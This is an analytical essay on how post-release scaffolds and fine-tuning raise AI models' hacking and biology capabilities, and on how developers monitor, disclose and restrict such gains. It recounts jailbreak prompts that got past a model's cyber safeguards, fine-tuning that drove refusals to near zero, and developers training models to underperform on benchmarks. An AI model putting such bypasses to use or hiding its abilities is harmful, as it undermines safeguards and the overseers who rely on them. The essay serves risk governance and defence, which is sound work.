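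Another proposal is to keep checking whether a model's safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other industries usually write one before release and seldom revise it. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, whose claims are linked to indicators that the developer keeps monitoring. When an indicator passes its limit, the developer can see which claim has failed and which conclusions depended on it. Cârlan and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on self-driving cars and demonstrated it on a safety case about hacking.

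Indicators tied to claims in the safety case suit outside discoveries better than a trigger that begins with a change to the model. A developer could claim that no known method gets its model above a certain score, and use the best replicated public result as the indicator. A new scaffold that beat that score would contradict a specific claim in the safety case, and the developer could hardly say that nothing relevant had happened. But the developer chooses the indicators, so a finding about an ability it doesn't track would still go unnoticed.

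### Searching for better methods

A developer can learn of new methods by paying someone to read papers and watch software repositories. This is cheap and finds most of what Redwood Research's testers would need, but it misses private methods. If a scaffold's builders tried it only on another company's model, someone still has to run it on the developer's model to get a score.

Contests can uncover unpublished methods. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, organised two in March 2025 and described them in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). In the first, AI agents and 152 active human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 hacking challenges, for a prize pool of $7,500. Petrov and Volkov chose the challenges expecting AI to solve about half, but four of the seven agents solved 19.

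The effort behind those agents varied a lot. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its software, while a lone participant had spent 17 hours adapting existing tools, and both solved 19 challenges. The challenges were too easy to show a difference between the two. The second contest had 62 challenges, which were more varied, and the 500-hour agent solved 20 of them. Palisade's own Claude Code agent, which had solved 19 of 20 a week earlier, solved only 5. About two-thirds of the new challenges required contact with another machine, and its scaffold wasn't designed for that.

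Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", standing rewards for getting more out of a model. In their contests, contestants chose their own models as well as their own software, so the results show what AI agents could do in general and don't measure the elicitation gain, g, of any one model. To measure that, a developer would need to name one released model and set a spending limit.

Turnout is also uncertain. None of the nine security startups that Palisade invited took part, although the best team in both contests came from another startup that volunteered. Larger prizes might attract more teams. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), contests for fully autonomous systems now offer much larger prize pools than ordinary hacking competitions. Ordinary competitions provide poor evidence about AI because organisers often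 can't tell who used it. One event, RitzSec, allowed limited AI help and afterwards banned around a hundred teams for breaking its rules.

Developers get little guidance on how to do this. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring released AI systems in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, found no trusted standards for the methods. Participants wanted a baseline for each system and an agreed deviation from it that would prompt a review, and they complained that third-party tests were often one-off. The open questions included what should trigger a new evaluation and when it is safe to stop evaluating an old model. One participant also asked who could act on any findings.

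### Reporting a dangerous capability

An outsider who finds a way to make a model much better at hacking can publish the method, tell the developer or keep quiet. Publishing also gives the method to attackers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a private route modelled loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. The finder reports the capability to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. These might be the government's cybersecurity agency and the model's developer for a hacking method, or the companies that make DNA to order for a biological one. The defenders get as much time as possible to respond before the public learns of the capability.

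This route can help even when nobody can withdraw the model. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. The government can't recall the tool, but it can track the improvements and develop countermeasures.

Developers would have to accept such reports. Several already have a form for reporting security flaws or harmful output. O'Brien and colleagues want an explicit option for reporting dangerous capabilities, and they want developers to assign staff to check the reports and to publish response times. A researcher who expects an answer within two weeks has less reason to publish the finding immediately.

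People who find new capabilities also have reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 the US government had no clear office to report to. Company employees and contractors had often signed non-disclosure agreements. In some fields testing itself could be illegal, for example if a model worked out classified facts about nuclear weapons. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, which could lead companies to report far too much or too little. The plan built partly on an executive order that required companies to share certain test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

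In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a wider system for reporting all flaws in general-purpose AI. It would include standard report forms, disclosure programmes at every provider, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a way to pass a report on to every company it affects. Sharing reports between companies matters for elicitation because a scaffold built for one model may work on several. Rao and colleagues quote the same group as saying that no central body exists to receive reports. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

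A better scaffold may not look like a flaw. Rao and colleagues use "flaw" to mean conditions in a system that lead to undesirable effects or policy violations, which is broad enough to include such a scaffold. But a disclosure programme that copied its rules from software security might reject the report because the model was working as intended. Malfunction reports for medical devices have the same gap.

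### Terms of service that restrict benchmarking

Researchers may not be allowed to run the tests. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of nine companies that sell access to their own models and counted six that restrict benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit certain uses of their models to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall think this wording "can plausibly extend" to benchmarking.

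The broad count is therefore six of nine, and the narrow count is one of nine. A university team measuring how well a model hacks isn't obviously competing with anyone, and Lee and Brumley published results for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in 2026. In the best-known case of enforcement, Anthropic cut off a rival, OpenAI, from Claude in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against the project.

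Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in research, auditing and governance. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider within a set period and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude some of the best researchers, since the winning team in Palisade's contests came from a company that sells this kind of software. The EU's code already gives some independent evaluators similar protection.

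Outsiders who are free to test still can't be sure that the model answering their requests is the one described in the company's safety report, because none of the nine companies lets anyone confirm it. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that labels each version of a model with a code calculated from its contents, so other companies could do the same.

### A worked rule

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer tests a hosted model on 400 hacking tasks and sets its capability threshold, T, at a score of 0.60. The model scores 0.20 at release. The developer allows 0.25 for gains from better elicitation over the next twelve months, after which it will do a full reassessment. It allows 0.05 for measurement error, about the 95 percent margin for a score near 0.50 on 400 tasks:

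1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.05

The release claim m + e + g < T then becomes

0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.50 < 0.60

and the developer releases the model. It also commits itself to two lines. If a replicated score exceeds 0.45, the release score plus the allowance for gains, it will reopen the assessment. If a replicated score reaches 0.60, it will also restrict the model while it reassesses. A score counts as replicated when someone other than the finder has reproduced it on tasks that the finder did not use for tuning.

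| Replicated score | Gain since release | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20, within the allowance | Log the result and add the method to the next round of tests |
| 0.50 | 0.30, above the allowance | Reopen the assessment |
| 0.62 | 0.42, and above the threshold | Reopen the assessment and impose interim restrictions |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar ladder, borrowed from a US system for ranking software flaws, with steps such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act".

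The developer should reopen the assessment even though the model, at 0.50, is still below the threshold, because it justified the release by assuming that gains would stay within 0.25, and they haven't. If its own testers confirm the 0.50, adding 0.05 for error leaves less than 0.05 for gains from new methods. The developer would have to argue that further gains will be smaller than that, despite having just underestimated earlier ones. If it can't, it should apply the safeguards it planned for a model above the threshold.

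With a measured score of 0.62, the true score could still be as low as 0.57. The developer restricts the model anyway because a proper reassessment takes weeks, and it can lift the restrictions afterwards if the result is wrong.

Logging the smaller gains also matters. Suppose four new scaffolds appear during the year and each adds 0.07, raising the score from 0.20 to 0.27, 0.34, 0.41 and then 0.48. A developer that reacted only to a jump of 0.10 over the previous best would not respond to any of them. If the developer measures from the release score instead, the fourth scaffold crosses the line at 0.45. Several experts warned O'Brien and colleagues about this kind of slow accumulation, comparing it to a frog in slowly heating water.

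If outsiders reach a score of 0.40 in the second month, they have used four-fifths of an allowance that had to last twelve months, and the rule's response of only logging the score would be too weak. The developer could fix this by bringing the next assessment forward whenever the allowance is being used much faster than an even pace over the twelve months.

### False alarms

Suppose a new scaffold's true score is 0.40, so the developer should only log it. On a test of 50 tasks, luck alone would push the measured score above 0.45 about 24 percent of the time. If twenty teams each tried an equally good scaffold on their own 50 tasks, the chance that at least one of them reported a score above the line would be

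1 − 0.76^20 ≈ 0.996

A developer that reopened its assessment after every first report would therefore do so constantly. Rerunning the lucky team's scaffold on 400 new tasks would produce a false alarm only about 2 percent of the time. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid for its long cyber runs, that check would cost $4,000.

More tasks don't help if the test itself is faulty. For example, the shortcut in Meta's memory corruption tasks raised GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.55 to 0.76. Under this rule, the higher score would have led to restrictions and the lower one only to a reassessment. The shortcut would also have helped in a replication on more tasks from the same generator, so someone has to read a sample of the successful runs.

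Replications can also miss real gains, as the drop from 19 of 20 to 5 of 62 for Palisade's agent suggests. A tester whose setup differs from the finder's in one important detail may wrongly conclude that there was no gain. It is safest to run the finder's code unchanged on the original tasks first, and to try new tasks only once that works.

### Unequal budgets

Suppose the release test allowed 10 million tokens per task, and the score rises by 0.05 each time the budget doubles. An outsider who allows 80 million tokens will score 0.35 with the developer's own scaffold and 0.50 with a better one.

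The rule should count the whole gain of 0.30, because an attacker can buy tokens as well as use the new scaffold, and gets 0.50 however much of the gain comes from each. The developer could correctly point out that at equal budgets the scaffold adds only 0.15, which is within the allowance, but that figure would matter only in a comparison of scaffolds.

Spending on a test needs a limit, or a tester with enough money could push a model over the threshold just by spending more. The developer should set the limit together with the threshold, based on what the attackers it worries about could afford. A limit in dollars works better than one in tokens. Codex cut GPT-5.5's cost per run on ExploitBench to about a fifth, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about five times as many attempts. Under a dollar limit, the score would reflect those extra attempts.

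### Saturated and overly hard benchmarks

A saturated benchmark would never trigger the rule. The invented benchmark leaves room for scores to rise, since both lines are well below 1.00. But once a model has crossed 0.60 and received stronger safeguards, the developer needs harder tasks to tell whether the model is approaching the next threshold.

Very hard tasks cause the opposite problem. A model may score zero with one scaffold after another because it keeps failing at the last step, then score highly once someone solves that step. The log would be empty until the day the developer had to impose restrictions. Partial scores give some warning. On ExploitBench, coaching helped GPT-5.5 with the earlier steps of an attack, even though the model still never ran its own code. The developer could set a separate threshold for one of these earlier steps.

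### Developers who tune to the test

A developer might train its model to do badly on tasks like those in the benchmark without removing the underlying ability. Outsiders who used the same benchmark would then get low scores too. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for any fixed set of tests while their systems change in ways the tests don't cover. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, which they expect to reduce the problem but not end it.

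A less obvious trick is to choose a larger allowance, which lets the developer ignore more findings while looking more cautious. With an allowance just under 0.35 instead of 0.25, the release claim would still hold, but the reopening line would move from 0.45 to almost 0.55. The developer could also test carelessly, report a release score of 0.10 and claim an allowance of almost 0.45, which puts the line in the same place. The line can't go any higher, because the release claim requires m + g to stay below T − e. The trick therefore raises the line by at most 0.10 here, provided that somebody outside the company knows the numbers and can check them.

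The replication requirement is probably the developer's best chance to avoid the rule. If the developer alone decides who reruns a finding and when, it can leave a score of 0.62 "awaiting replication" for months. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator could assign the work to an independent tester with a deadline, and the developer could agree in advance to treat the score as replicated if it refuses the tester access.

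## What can be changed after release: hosted models and gpt-oss

Reopening an assessment is only useful if the developer can still change something. A developer can restrict a hosted model within hours, although some of the burden falls on customers. If it has published the model's weights, it can't change the copies people have downloaded, so it has to address most of the risks before release.

### Five ways to restrict a hosted model

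*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures a developer can take when a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after release. It covers both risks that release tests miss and improvements users make afterwards, such as giving a model new tools or agent software. The table shows the five groups of measures and the likely drawbacks of each.

| Restriction | Examples | Likely cost to customers |
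|---|---|---|
| On particular users | Block known abusers, or serve only an approved list | Small for a few bans; with an approved list, everyone left off it loses the model |
| On frequency of use | Cap requests per hour or the number of applications | Heavy users wait, and long-running agents stop partway |
| On abilities or features | Accept only shorter inputs, end fine-tuning, filter dangerous output | Long prompts stop working, and filters block some legitimate work |
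| On purposes | Ban high-stakes uses, cut off web browsing or other tools | Products that depend on those uses or tools fail |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, sometimes with its predecessors | Every application built on the model fails unless it has a substitute |

In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of requests customers can make per hour. Agent software that used to stall a few minutes into each hour becomes practical, startups package it for ordinary customers, and someone uses it to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and tightening its tracking.

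Capping requests is a suitable response to elicitation findings because most scaffolds make many requests, but it may hurt customers more than attackers. A 300-turn run, the maximum in ExploitBench, would take five hours at 60 requests an hour. That delay would make a product that has to answer in minutes unusable, but an attacker could leave the run going overnight or split the work across several accounts.

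Cutting off a model's built-in tools has a similar weakness, because an outsider's software can read commands from the model's ordinary text and run them. Palisade's agent solved only eight fewer hacking exercises when it had to work that way. Blocking accounts is easy, and Anthropic did it during the 2025 espionage campaign, but it doesn't stop another group from building the same framework. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues note that this steers the model away from such answers without removing its ability to give them, so a jailbreak may bring them back.

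Withdrawing a model does more harm the longer it has been in use. Microsoft shut down its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before anyone had built much on either. But an outside team may publish a better scaffold a year after release, when hospitals or power companies depend on the model and a sudden shutdown could kill people. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and such customers to agree in advance on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. An older model is a poor choice if the new scaffold works on it too.

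Contracts and competitors can also discourage a developer from acting. A company that has promised customers a minimum uptime has a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing an exception into the contract. A cautious company may also lose customers to a rival that keeps selling an equally dangerous model. They mention a mutual insurance club, like those of shipowners, as one way to cover part of the loss.

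Because of these costs, they would set a low bar for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the developer needs those thresholds and continuous logging to support its restrictions. The developer should also tell customers what it has restricted. In June 2026, a day after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic backed away from hidden limits on the model's abilities because AI researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

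### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two days later, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 altogether. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with the same weights and stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners.

On 12 June, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, in any country, access to either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers could still use its other models.

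News agencies that saw Lutnick's letter described his reasons differently. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). Both accounts fit a letter in which he named a danger but did not explain what had changed since the release three days earlier.

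The change, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in reacting to the government's concerns.

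A hole in the safeguards, discovered after launch, probably led to the suspension. Anthropic already knew that the underlying model was dangerous, which is why it had added the safeguards. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do more than Anthropic meant to allow, but no more than Anthropic already knew it could do. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could produce it, including the small Haiku 4.5.

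This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong incentive to play the finding down. The comparison with weaker models shows only that these particular flaws were easy, not whether the same prompts would have worked on harder ones. On that question, Anthropic states only that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Politics may also have played a part, since the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

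The government's legal position was uncertain. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used this power under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. Others pointed out that customers use such models remotely, and that the export rules don't control remote access.

Anthropic ended the dispute with a much milder measure, a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. About 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Lutnick lifted the ban because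 Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

Neither side had a published rule for how serious a bypass must be to justify a suspension. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed rule scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others can obtain the technique. One could score a new scaffold on the same four points, but the reporting programme Anthropic announced with the proposal again covers only jailbreaks.

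Hosting also lets a developer relax its restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and later rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses. Waiting for the narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI could not have corrected gpt-oss in this way, because it published the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to find out beforehand what a determined attacker could do with the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. The paper assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

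For "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model lost no general ability. Safety training therefore offers little protection once an attacker has the weights.

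For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist data. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking exercises with a command line and a web browser, and reserved professional-level exercises for the final test. OpenAI also used simulated networks that require a longer series of steps.

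They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. For biology, they also compared them with those of open-weight models that anyone could already download. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
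|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four outside tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
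| Professional hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0 | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped a lot in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse. It made little difference in hacking, where the original model hadn't refused and browsing found something useful only 4 percent of the time. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking exercise to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching open-source code on their own computer could make that many attempts, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

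Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, without significantly advancing the frontier. They called the added risk small. Their comparison may overstate that risk, because they did not fine-tune the other models, which would probably have improved too.

### What the simple scaffolds may have missed

Wallace and colleagues admit that their scaffolds were basic and they may not have reached the model's full ability. They mention hierarchical scaffolds, in which an agent tracks its progress and hands tasks to sub-agents, and specialised security software. The framework behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected a month after gpt-oss's release worked in much this way.

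The model's failures in the hacking tests also look partly fixable. It misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Lee and Brumley's coaching in ExploitBench addressed similar habits and helped GPT-5.5 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wei and colleagues got their largest gain from another open-weight model by letting it rewrite its own prompt. Wallace and colleagues did not try prompt rewriting for hacking. The additional methods they did try, such as choosing the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points.

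On the other hand, a score of zero on the simulated networks suggests that the model lacked some of the necessary skills, and a scaffold helps most when a model can already do each part of a task. Evidence from other models can't establish whether a scaffold would help this one. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so an outside team could test it on the same kinds of tasks with a hierarchical scaffold and a large token budget.

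The team would need to give o3 the same scaffold, because OpenAI's argument depends on gpt-oss being weaker than o3 and on o3 being below the High threshold. A scaffold that improved both models equally would leave gpt-oss weaker than o3 but could raise o3 to the threshold. OpenAI could then still restrict o3, but not gpt-oss.

### A wider margin, or a comparison with what already exists

The argument for a wider margin starts from time. In the invented example from the previous section, the developer allowed only 0.25 for later gains because it would reassess the model after twelve months and could restrict it if necessary. If the same developer published the weights and expected people to use them for two years, gains at the same pace would come to 0.50, and the release claim m + e + g < T would fail:

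0.20 + 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.75 > 0.60

Gains may slow down, so doubling the allowance could be too cautious. But a developer that publishes a model's weights also has to account for fine-tuning, which users of a hosted model can do only if the developer permits it. By this reasoning, some models are safe enough to host but too risky to publish.

The reply is that a developer should count only the risk its release adds. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, withholding another one protects hardly anybody, however narrow its margin. Wallace and colleagues relied more on this comparison than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. The fact that nobody can take back a released model can therefore support either side, since it applies both to the developer's own model and to those already in circulation.

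The reply works less well when many developers use it in turn. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 0.40 and each new release adds 0.03. The seventh release reaches 0.61 and crosses the threshold of 0.60, although each developer added only a little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend judging absolute risk as well as added risk.

Under-elicitation can also distort the comparison. With Meta's prompt and twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equally good at buffer overflows, and the large gap between them appeared only when they were tested with Naptime. A new open-weight model may likewise look no better than its rivals in a simple scaffold but be much better in one that somebody builds a year later.

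The comparison is therefore most convincing when all the models are far below the threshold and the developer has tested them with strong scaffolds. Near the threshold, the comparison can't replace a safety margin. For gpt-oss, the case was fairly strong in hacking, where even the fine-tuned model was weak, but less certain in biology. OpenAI had by then treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the threshold was no longer far beyond what its models could do.

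### What a later finding can still change for open weights

A developer that learns of a new scaffold for its open-weight model can test the next model with that scaffold before release, and can raise its allowance for later capability gains if the old one was too small. It can also decide to host the next model and keep the weights private. The EU's code mentions recall, but asking people to delete their copies won't stop an attacker.

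Companies that host the model for others have more power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI runs on cloud providers' computers, because big models need a lot of memory and renting is usually cheaper. These providers could identify who is running a dangerous model and shut it down, but they would miss small users and attackers who have suitable hardware of their own. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks for customers such as new ones renting more than 1,000 chips for three months, which comes to over two million chip-hours. Wei and colleagues used eight chip-hours to improve their hacking agent, so checks at that level would not catch similar work.

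A finding can also help defenders prepare. If a scaffold makes an open-weight model good at exploiting one kind of flaw, software companies can look for that flaw first. If the scaffold still needs hundreds of attempts, network operators can watch for repeated failed attempts. For biology, Wallace and colleagues call for broader investment in making society more resilient.

Developers of hosted models may also have to respond. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger hosted model. The hosted model's developer withdraws the model even from approved customers, because attackers could break into their accounts. The developer then gets a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better defences, and restores the service once tests show that the defences work.
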